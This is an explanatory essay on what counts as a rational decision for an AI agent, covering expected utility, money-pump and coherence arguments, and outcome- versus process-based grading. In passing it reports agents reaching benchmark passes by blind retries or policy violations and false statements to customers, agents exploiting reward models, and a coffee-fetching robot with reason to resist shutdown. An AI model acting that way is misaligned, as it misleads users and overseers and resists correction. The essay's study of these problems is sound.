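# What it means for an AI agent to make the right decision, and whether an absolutely rational agent can be defined

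## What is a rational agent, and what would an absolute definition of one have to do?

In decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence, a rational agent is one that chooses the best option available to it, given its goals and information. An agent is any system that receives observations and selects actions, such as a person, a firm, a chess program, a delivery robot or, loosely, even a thermostat. Decision theory studies what makes such choices good. It developed mostly to study human choices, but anyone who builds a machine that makes decisions also needs an account of what it means to decide well. The most ambitious account would be a definition precise enough to single out an ideal agent, whose choices are right by a standard that nobody has arbitrarily stipulated. Theorists disagree about whether such a definition exists.

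### An umbrella and a forecast

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the standard theory with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. The walker has two *options*, taking the umbrella or leaving it at home. There are two *states*, rain and no rain, which are ways the world might be that the walker does not control. Each option leads to one *outcome* in each state. The options, states and outcomes together make up a *decision problem*.

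A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely a state is. Theorists often interpret it as the agent's own degree of confidence. A *utility* is a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. To *prefer* one thing to another is to consider it more desirable or more worth choosing.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
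|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and unencumbered: 10 | 4 |

The last column shows the *expected utility* of each option, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The formula is EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), where P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if one chooses option A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the theory recommends taking it. If the chance of rain were below one half and the utilities stayed the same, the theory would recommend leaving the umbrella at home.

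The utilities must represent more than an order of preference. Suppose the walker ranks the three outcomes as before, but the numbers are now 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and unencumbered. Taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the better choice is now to leave it. If the utilities recorded only the ranking, both sets of numbers would describe the same preferences, yet the theory would recommend a different action for each.

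Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to give meaning to the distances between the numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. One offers the agent a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, and adjusts the odds until the agent finds the lottery exactly as good as the middle outcome. For the first walker, a sure dry walk with the umbrella is as good as an even chance of the best outcome or a soaking. The second walker would accept a one-in-three chance of the best outcome in place of the sure dry walk. The two get different advice because they have different attitudes to umbrellas and rain. The zero point and unit of the scale are still arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so one agent's 5 can't be compared with another's.

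Expected utility theory has three parts: a utility function, a probability function, and the rule that an agent should rank its options by their probability-weighted average utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning rationality in choosing means to ends one already has. The theory does not require those ends to be selfish, and it offers little help in judging whether they are good. Theorists have challenged each of the three parts, and they also dispute which consistency conditions preferences must meet before utilities and probabilities can represent them.

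### What agents choose and what they should choose

The recommendation to take the umbrella is *normative* because it concerns what the walker should do. What walkers actually do is a *descriptive* question, and evidence about one question does not automatically apply to the other.

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which people often depart from expected utility theory. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first and the chance of $5 million in the second, but no assignment of utilities to the three sums gives both of these options the higher expected utility. The Stanford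 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports a 1974 experiment in which 17 of 29 subjects chose this way. Such results have persuaded most researchers that expected utility theory does not describe people accurately, but the number of people who choose this way cannot show whether they are making a mistake.

Researchers now ask the descriptive question about language models too. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes in four domains, including animals and countries, and fitted a utility ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 94.4 per cent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites tests of the standard conditions on preference, including those for lotteries. Models broke these conditions widely, though less when they reasoned at greater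 length. The two findings are compatible, because an agent can choose consistently between pairs of outcomes without weighing gambles over them consistently. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) questions the fitting itself, arguing that a fixed set of stated preferences matters less than whether those preferences carry over to new cases.

All of this is useful to know about the models, but it doesn't determine what they ought to choose. *Revealed Rationality* points out that an agent could satisfy every consistency condition and still act on terrible probabilities and a terrible utility function.

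### A definition nobody could run

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the safety of advanced AI, put the normative question in a form that suits machines. They ask what it means to make a good decision, and they want the answer to be a precisely defined process. The process would take a description of an environment, an agent inside it, and some set of preferences, and would identify the best action available to that agent. They grant that nobody could run such a process. It would serve as a criterion of rightness, a statement of what makes a decision right, and a working machine would need a different decision procedure that approximates it and needs less computation.

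One reason to want such an impractical definition is that testing has limits. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that searches by trial, variation and selection, to design an oscillating circuit on a real circuit board. One design avoided the capacitors a human engineer would have used. It turned the tracks on the board into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from nearby computers. If Bird and Layzell had tested the algorithm on a simulated board with only the features they thought relevant, they would have seen nothing odd, because the simulation would have contained no radio waves. A highly capable agent will meet situations that its designers neither tested nor imagined. Soares and Fallenstein argue that trusting it in those situations requires a theoretical reason to expect good decisions from its algorithm,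 which in turn requires knowing what a good decision is.

Their other reason, given in their wider research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), comes from the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, had to be a hoax. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move in chess follows necessarily from the position on the board. The Turk did have a person inside, but Poe was wrong to think that a machine couldn't play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play it perfectly. The computer would generate the tree of all legal continuations, mark each finished game as a win, a loss or a draw, and work backwards, giving every earlier position the best result that the player to move can force.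 The tree is finite, since a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but it is far too large for any real computer. The reference entry *unbounded analysis* calls this kind of answer an "unbounded solution", meaning one that works given unlimited computing power.

Deep Blue, the program that beat the human world champion, came forty-six years after Shannon's paper, and it did not search the whole tree either. In a later essay for MIRI, Soares wrote that the perfect method was valuable because it supplied the concepts of game trees and backtracking, without which a programmer could hardly say what a chess heuristic was meant to approximate. Soares proposes a test for other problems: if you could not say how to write the program even for a computer the size of Jupiter, you are probably not ready to write a practical version.

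That claim about the order of work is debatable. The research agenda concedes that in many fields application came before theory, and it limits the claim to applications where mistakes can kill people. Engineers built language models, for example, and researchers now measure the models' preferences, without any agreed definition of the best decision. One can build a capable agent without that definition, but it is harder to say why one should expect the agent to choose well in circumstances nobody has tried.

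### What the obvious recipe leaves open

A rational agent could be defined as one that lists its options, computes the expected utility of each, and takes the one with the highest. Something like this is enough for chess, because the rules settle which moves a player may make and which position follows each move. The walker's table was just as easy, because its rows and cells were already filled in. Outside games and textbook examples, somebody has to supply the options and their outcomes.

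The first difficulty is with the rows, which list the agent's options. Suppose a robot runs a fixed program in a deterministic world. Given what it observes this morning, it will output "take the umbrella", and unless it malfunctions it could not output anything else. It is then unclear in what sense leaving the umbrella was an option. An engineer might answer by listing the commands that the robot's motors accept. But such a list can be incomplete, as it would have been for the oscillator, because nobody would have thought to include "use the board as a radio". It is hard to list everything an agent can do when the boundary between the agent and its surroundings is unclear.

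Filling in the table's cells is harder, and Soares and Fallenstein give this problem most of their attention. Even if we grant that the robot has two options, the table needs an entry for the one it will not take, so we have to say what the world would be like if the program produced an output that it does not in fact produce. With umbrellas the answer seems clear, because the weather does not depend on the choice. It is much less clear when another party has read the robot's code, predicted its output and acted on the prediction. When we imagine the other choice, we could hold the prediction fixed or let it change as well, and these two approaches can put different numbers in the table and so recommend different options. In the formula for expected utility, the difficulty is how to interpret the subscript A, the supposition that the agent chooses A, and decision theorists disagree about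 this. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that maximising expected utility determines the best action only in combination with some method for working out what would happen under each option.

Practical definitions can take these matters as given. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that learn from rewards, counts an action as perfectly rational if it belongs to a policy that maximises the true value function, roughly the total reward the agent can really expect from its present state onwards. Researchers can use this definition to measure how far a trained agent falls short. But it assumes a set of actions and a true value for what follows them, and Soares and Fallenstein's questions start with those assumptions.

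### Four tests for an absolute definition

If someone supplied the process that Soares and Fallenstein describe, it would also define an ideal agent, the one that always does what the process returns. "Absolute" has no settled meaning in the field, so here we call a definition *absolute* if it is complete, non-relative, stable and satisfiable. Each of these four requirements addresses a concern in the literature, but we group them only to organize the question.

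The tests apply only to definitions that already aim at the best choice by the agent's own utilities. This excludes the rule "take the first option on the list", which nobody would call rational even though it gives a verdict in any problem that comes with a list and the simplest machine can follow it. An absolute definition takes preferences as an input, so rational agents can want different things and may rightly choose differently.

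A *complete* definition determines which options are rational in every decision problem, even if several options sometimes tie. We want this because an agent most needs a standard in situations its designers did not foresee, and an incomplete definition may well have gaps there. Soares and Fallenstein likewise require the procedure to identify the best action in all settings, including those with no clear boundary between agent and environment.

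A *non-relative* definition doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of prior, machine or class of problems. A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent gives to possible worlds before it has any evidence. The machine matters because some theories favour simple hypotheses and measure simplicity by the length of a program on a particular computer. If a definition left the prior open, two designers could both follow it, start from different priors and call opposite choices rational. In their research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein ask which distribution over possible worlds we should use to evaluate an agent.

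A definition is *stable* if an agent following it would not want to abandon it. Some decision theories, in some situations, lead an agent to conclude that it should stop using them. Soares and Fallenstein borrow the phrase "unstable under reflection" for this defect. A machine that can rewrite its own code might act on that conclusion, and would then follow a standard its designers did not choose.

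Last, a definition is *satisfiable* if some agent could meet it, at least in principle. A standard that no possible agent could meet would describe no agent, and it would be strange to blame a machine for falling short of it. Researchers disagree about how much idealisation "in principle" allows. One of Soares and Fallenstein's own candidate definitions needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can do this for every program, but they call the requirement forgivable in a definition. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) instead follows the economist Herbert Simon in suggesting that we may have to judge an agent's decision relative to the information, time and resources it had at the time.

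## By which facts and whose goals is a decision right?

Herbert Simon suggested judging a decision by the information the agent had at the time, but that is one of several possible standards. Suppose a patient will die without treatment, and the doctor has two treatments available. Her evidence strongly suggests that treatment A is the cure and treatment B is fatal, but the evidence is misleading, and B is the cure. Benjamin Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, uses this case to ask what she ought to do. She should give B if we judge by the facts, and A if we judge by her evidence. Now suppose she also misread the evidence and became convinced that B was the cure. If we judge by her beliefs, she should give B, and doing so would save the patient because her mistake happens to cancel the error in the evidence.

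The philosopher Derek Parfit gave these standards their usual names. As The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not knowing everything that matters* explains, an act is wrong by each standard if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, under a certain condition. For the *fact-relative* sense, the condition is that we know all the morally relevant facts. For the *belief-relative* sense, it is that our beliefs about those facts are true. For the *evidence-relative* sense, it is that we believe what the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe, and that those beliefs are true. Parfit was defining moral wrongness, but the same distinctions apply to any choice that can turn out better or worse.

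The belief-relative standard is the easiest to meet, and Kiesewetter thinks it is too easy, because an agent could escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth. Machines can still be tested against it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) compared models' decisions to accept or refuse contracts with the models' own estimates of their chances of success. The decisions were approximately rational given those estimates. But a model that overrated its abilities could pass this test while accepting contracts that its record of failure gave it reason to refuse.

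### A drug that is never the best one

Choosing between the facts and the evidence is harder. Much of the debate concerns a case that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which. Let a complete cure be worth 100, partial relief 90 and death 0, and assume that drug A is certain to bring partial relief.

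| | B cures, C kills (probability 0.5) | C cures, B kills (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Drug B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Drug C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Jill should obviously give drug A. Yet A is not the best option in either column, so a doctor who knew all the facts would never give it. The exact numbers don't matter much, since A has the highest expected utility as long as partial relief is worth more than 50. Holly Smith's *Moral Decision Guides* (2022) uses a different scale, on which a cure is worth 50, relief 40 and death −100. The safe drug then has an expected utility of 40, compared with −25 for either of the others.

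*Objectivists* hold that what an agent ought to do depends on the facts, whatever the agent believes or has evidence for. They can say that deliberation aims to find out what is best given those facts. A doctor reads the literature to find out which drug will cure her patient, and she cares about the evidence because she cares about the cure. G. E. Moore, who defended the view in 1912, added that we can be justified in saying we ought to do something if it is probably the best option, even if it turns out not to be. Objectivists also separate wrongdoing from blame. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Peter Graham imagines that Chen flips a light switch to help someone find a wallet, with no way of knowing that the switch will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. Objectivists would say that Chen acts wrongly but deserves no blame.

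Moore's reply doesn't help Jill, because she already knows that drug A is not the best option. The drugs most likely to be best are B and C, and each has an even chance of killing her patient. In *Ifs and Oughts*, Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane (2010) find the same fault in a more ordinary case. A driver on a country road comes to a blind intersection. Very probably no car is coming, so speeding through is very probably the best option, but the driver still shouldn't do it. The probability that an option is best doesn't account for how bad the outcome will be if it isn't. For the same reason, the walker with the umbrella needed utilities that recorded more than a ranking.

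Graham's better answer is that some wrongs are much more serious than others. A conscientious doctor can use a decision theory to combine her probabilities with the values that an objective moral theory assigns to the possible outcomes, and follow the result. She will then give drug A. Smith objects that objectivism itself does not cover risk, so the recommendation comes from the decision theory and depends on Jill's evidence. That brings back a second, subjective "ought", which Graham wanted to avoid.

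It isn't clear how much disagreement remains after this. The blog post *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) suggests that a conscientious person ultimately cares about how good the results actually are, and chooses the option with the best prospects given the evidence. That seems the right way to combine the two in a definition of a rational agent. What the agent knows should affect how much weight an outcome gets in the decision, but it need not affect the outcome's value.

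### The miners and the adviser

The miners puzzle, which Kolodny and MacFarlane take from Parfit, has the same structure. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and we don't know which. Water is rising, and we have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If we block the right one, everyone survives, and if we block the wrong one, everyone drowns. If we block neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner drowns.

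| | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 survive | 0 survive |
| Block shaft B | 0 survive | 10 survive |
| Block neither | 9 survive | 9 survive |

If the two locations are equally likely, blocking one shaft saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine, so we ought to block neither. But it also seems true that we ought to block A if the miners are in A, and B if they are in B. Since they are in one or the other, ordinary logic implies that we ought to block A or we ought to block B, which contradicts the first conclusion.

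Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by denying that *modus ponens* (inferring Q from "if P, then Q" and P) is always valid. Vuko Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, keeps the rule and rejects the two conditionals. If the miners are in A, he argues, blocking A would be the best thing to happen, but it still isn't what we ought to do. If we blocked A on a hunch and found all ten alive, we would be delighted, but we would still have to admit that we took a reckless risk. Andrić's solution requires us to give up less, since Jill's case already requires us to separate the best result from the right choice.

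Kolodny and MacFarlane also give an argument from advice, which Andrić leaves aside. Suppose someone who knows where the miners are tells us, "No, you ought to block shaft A." This adviser seems to disagree with us, even though we were right by our own evidence. But if the adviser meant "ought" in a fact-relative sense and we meant it in an evidence-relative one, we would not be disagreeing. Two senses would also be too few. Another adviser might not know where the miners are but know enough about the local rock to see that blocking A is now the way to guarantee nine survivors. That advice relies on more than our evidence and less than all the facts. Philip Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, adds that distinguishing senses of "ought" can't settle a decision, because the agent still has to know what to do.

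An evidence-relative standard therefore has to specify whose evidence counts, and at what time. The obvious choice is the evidence available to the agent when it acts. By that standard, we were right to leave both shafts open before the adviser spoke, and we should block A afterwards if we have reason to trust the advice. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this doesn't explain why the adviser says "no", but that problem is mainly about what "ought" means in conversation. The agent still knows what to do at either time. Deciding what counts as available is harder, for instance when an agent could have looked something up and didn't.

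### Grading results and grading reasoning

Developers face a version of this choice when they test and train AI agents. They can score the result, which is called *outcome-based* grading, or the steps that led to it, which is called *process-based* grading. Suppose a developer trains an agent on many cases like Jill's and awards one point for each complete cure. An agent that always gives drug A will never score, while one that gambles will score about half the time, so training will favour gambling. If the developer instead scores every result from 0 to 100, the cautious agent will average about 90 and the gambler about 50. Outcome-based grading can therefore reward good decisions on average if the scale reflects what matters and there are enough cases for luck to even out.

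Those conditions often fail. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that the result of a choice usually depends on things outside the decision maker's control, and that results directly measure decision quality only under strong assumptions. *AudioRSI* (2026) describes the usual reward for training models to reason about sound, which gives credit for a correct answer and for using the required format, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful analysis. How much this matters depends on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models rarely reached correct answers to mathematical problems through invalid reasoning. But when they had to choose the better of two responses, where a random guess is right half the time, they often chose correctly and gave flawed reasons.

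In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 coding-agent runs that a benchmark counted as successful because the final change to the software passed a set of tests. They classified 10.7 per cent of these as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent retried blindly, undid its own progress, skipped verification or worked in a muddled order. The agents were built on eight models, and the rate ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 per cent depending on the model.

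The share was larger in *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), which tested three models as customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. In 27 to 78 per cent of the successes that the benchmark reported, the agent had committed a violation, such as breaking the company's policy or giving the customer false information.

Neither study measures luck in quite the sense of Jill's case. Repeated attempts can be a sensible strategy if tests are easy to run and mistakes are easy to reverse, and an agent can break a company rule for good reasons. Sahoo and colleagues judged conduct by comparing each run with other successful runs on the same task, so their standard depends partly on outcomes. Cao and colleagues judged it by the companies' written policies, and had GPT-5, one of the models they were testing, decide whether the agents had followed them.

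Mathematics has a standard of this kind because a step in a proof is either valid or not, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes training a model to check proofs as well as write them. In other fields, developers often train a second model to score the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models can be biased and that the agent in training may learn to exploit them, whereas outcome rewards are reliable if the checker is trustworthy but don't directly show which steps helped. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that step scores can reward fluent but incorrect solutions, and work best when developers combine them with information about the outcome.

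A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. *GroundEval* (2026) instead scores the observable record of what the agent did, including what evidence it could see. This is close to what an evidence-relative standard requires, since nobody can judge whether Jill chose well without knowing what information she had.

### Whose goals count?

Even if we knew exactly how likely the evidence makes each outcome, someone would still have to say how good each outcome would be. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, on which a rational agent selects the action "expected to maximize its performance measure", given its observations and built-in knowledge. This definition makes rationality relative to the agent's evidence, but it doesn't specify where the performance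 measure comes from.

The user of a holiday-booking agent might want two quiet weeks by the sea, while the company that built the agent scores it on the number of bookings it completes. Training may also have given the agent a goal that nobody intended, such as finishing each conversation quickly. With the same evidence about hotels, the agent could choose differently depending on which of these goals it pursued, and each choice would be rational relative to the goal it served.

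The law partly answers this for human agents, who owe loyalty to the *principal* they act for. Desai and Riedl find that computer science has no equivalent of the duties concerning loyalty and conflicts of interest, and argue that developers should include them when they align AI agents. Under such a duty, the booking agent could not put the company's bookings ahead of the user's holiday. But loyalty to the user can't be the only requirement, because a user may ask for something harmful, as in Desai and Riedl's example of a user who orders 200,000 false political posts.

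In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell makes a more general criticism of what he calls the *standard model* of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and count it as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve that objective. He argues that people can't specify what they want completely and correctly, so a capable machine may achieve exactly what they asked for and do great damage in the process. It may also resist correction. A robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

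Russell's alternative is a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which is initially uncertain what those preferences are. It treats human behaviour as evidence about them. It still maximises expected utility, but it has a reason to ask and to accept correction. Suppose the booking agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the user will like a trip, which would have a utility of 10, and a 40 per cent chance that the user will hate it, which would have a utility of −10. Booking immediately has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2, and doing nothing has 0. If the agent asks first, and the user knows whether they would like the trip, the agent books it only if they would. Asking then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, minus any utility lost by asking.

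The same reasoning gives the agent an incentive to let the user switch it off, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). The agent loses this incentive if it becomes certain what the user wants, and it can gain an incentive to resist if the user is likely to make mistakes. Uncertainty about preferences doesn't settle what the agent should do when people want incompatible things.

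Russell's proposal changes the machine's goals but keeps the same standard of rational choice, which applies equally well to terrible goals. Smith quotes an example from Graham in which the devil reasons that he ought to cause a plague instead of an earthquake, because a plague will cause more suffering. If the evidence supports his prediction, his choice is rational given his goals, even though it is atrocious by ours. Unless some goals are themselves irrational, a definition that takes preferences as an input must count him as rational, and better reasoning would only make him more dangerous.

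## Is an agent rational if its preferences are consistent?

A devil who ranks a plague above an earthquake may have perfectly orderly preferences. Many decision theorists hold that order is all rationality requires of preferences, whatever their content. They usually spell it out with four conditions, or *axioms*, which von Neumann and Morgenstern built into a theorem in the 1940s. The axioms apply to *lotteries*, which give each of several outcomes some probability. As Elliott Thornley sets them out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), they amount to this:

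- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse than Y.

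Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a way to assign utilities to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The theorem doesn't show that the agent calculates expected utilities, or that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms. To argue that agents ought to satisfy them, philosophers usually describe cases in which an agent that violates an axiom loses money.

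### Paying to go round in a circle

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who can choose a cup with one lump of sugar (A), two lumps (B) or three (C). She can't taste a difference of one lump, so she prefers the healthier cup, A to B and B to C. She can taste a difference of two lumps, and she prefers C to A because she has a sweet tooth. If she starts with A and will pay $1 to swap her cup for one she prefers, she will exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She is then $3 poorer and has the cup she started with, and the seller can repeat the same trades.

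A *Dutch book* is a similar trap that exploits inconsistent beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks rain is 60 per cent likely and no rain is also 60 per cent likely. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather. A bookmaker can set up such a sure loss if and only if the agent's probabilities break the laws of probability, but the Dutch book argument places no limits on what the agent prefers.

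If the coffee drinker knows all three offers in advance, she can avoid the loss by stopping at C, because she can see that taking B would lead her to buy back A. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The drinker starts with A, and the seller first offers to go away for $1. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B, and if she refuses that, A for C. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take C at the last offer. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between getting B and paying $1 to keep A. She prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so she pays, even though she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

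Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that philosophers have disputed both whether agents like the coffee drinker can be exploited and whether being exploitable makes them irrational. Most people with odd preferences will never meet a seller who exploits them. Losing money to someone who knows more than you isn't a fault either, so Gustafsson lets the coffee drinker know every offer beforehand. Some theorists even argue that a seller who can predict choices could profit from agents whose preferences are consistent. Gustafsson answers that paying the dollar was sensible given the coffee drinker's preferences, so the fault must lie in those preferences, and the payment is only a symptom of it.

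That is persuasive for cycles, since she would always rather have a different cup from the one she holds. But it does not establish the other axioms, or even all of transitivity. An agent might be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but prefer A to C. Mongin points out that the classic argument doesn't cover such cases, because they contain no cycle.

### The egg and the album

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent not representable as an expected utility maximiser is liable to choose a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. They argue that advanced AI systems would avoid such strategies and will therefore maximise expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems and found that none of them proves the claim about dominated strategies.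 Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention such strategies. The complete class theorem does, but its proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley concentrates on completeness, which here is a property of an agent's preferences and not of a definition of rationality. Imagine choosing between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. You prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would settle the matter. If the dollar makes no difference, you have a *preferential gap*, and your preferences are incomplete. (The inference needs some further assumptions about rational choice, which van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out in *Small amendment arguments*.)

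Suppose an agent with this gap holds the egg. A dealer offers it the album for the egg, and then the egg minus a dollar for the album. The agent's preferences allow both swaps but don't require either, and an agent that makes both loses a dollar. Thornley suggests that an agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading away the egg, an agent that follows this rule refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album.

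The rule blocks every money pump that exploits incomplete preferences. Thornley also argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason backwards. If such an agent would later have to choose between two options that are both worse than one available now, it would foresee this and take the better option now. So an advanced agent could have incomplete preferences and avoid dominated strategies without being an expected utility maximiser.

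Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent puts a price on every switch between possible worlds, and no series of switches that ends where it began costs it money overall. Then its preferences contain no three-step cycle. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The theorem assumes complete preferences, since the agent has a price for every switch. Shah agreed that the result depended on this assumption, and said that the case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI systems will have goals at all.

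In his book, Gustafsson replies more directly with a principle he calls *decision-tree separability*, on which what it is rational to choose now depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the agent holds the album, it can no longer get the egg without paying, so its earlier refusal of the egg should not count, but under Thornley's rule it does. Gustafsson thinks that money pumps support completeness, transitivity and independence, and that something close to a money pump supports continuity. But his arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* he argues that the case for transitivity fails if rational agents may have incomplete preferences.

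The coherence argument therefore depends heavily on separability. Separability has some appeal, because it stops agents from continuing a bad investment just because they have already spent money on it. But an engineer could easily give a machine a record of the options it has refused, which would save it money, so the argument looks weak as a forecast about advanced machines. Whether an *ideally* rational agent may have gaps in its preferences is harder to settle.

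*Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013) observes that orthodox theory gives no advice to people who cannot compare some of their options, although such gaps are common in ordinary life. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers an AI developer who forces a person to choose between two answers she cannot compare. She may choose differently next time, and an assistant that assumes her preferences are complete will treat this as irrational. The paper also proposes giving up continuity, so that a command to shut down takes absolute priority. Under continuity, an agent that values finishing its task will always accept some risk of disobeying the command, if the risk is small enough.

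### May a rational agent dislike risk?

The philosopher Lara Buchak is a well-known critic of independence. The requirement she criticizes is easiest to see in Allais's two choices, where many people violate it. In each choice, one of a hundred tickets is drawn at random. On eleven of the tickets, both choices offer the same two options, $1 million for sure or ten chances in eleven of $5 million. The other eighty-nine pay $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option you take. According to independence, those eighty-nine tickets should not affect your preference.

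Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that they can, because they change how bad the worst case is compared with the alternative. An agent may reasonably care about the spread of a gamble's results as well as their average. Her rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p². Let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

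| Option | Expected utility | Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 10% $5 million, 89% $1 million, 1% nothing | 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| 11% $1 million | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| 10% $5 million | 0.20 | 2 × 0.10² = 0.02 |

The cautious agent takes the certain million and then the chance of five, as Allais's subjects often do.

Such an agent can lose money too. Suppose that eighty-nine of the tickets pay $1 million at once, and anyone who draws one of the other eleven must then choose between $1 million and the gamble for $5 million. Before the draw, the agent prefers to take the million if it draws one of the eleven. After drawing one, it values the million at 1 and the gamble at 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, so it will gamble. If it foresees this, it will pay a small fee in advance to commit itself to taking the million, although it could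 have had the million for free by sticking to its plan. As in the disagreement about the egg and the album, someone who defends the agent can reply that it should stick to the plan, and someone who accepts separability will answer that the plan no longer binds it once the situation has changed.

If Buchak is right, two rational agents with the same utilities and the same probabilities may choose differently, so a definition of rational choice would need the agent's attitude to risk as a third input.

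### Do language models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The models had to answer with one letter and saw each pair in both orders. The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome, treating leftover inconsistency as random variation. The fit was better for larger models, and in the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. The value larger models placed on a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

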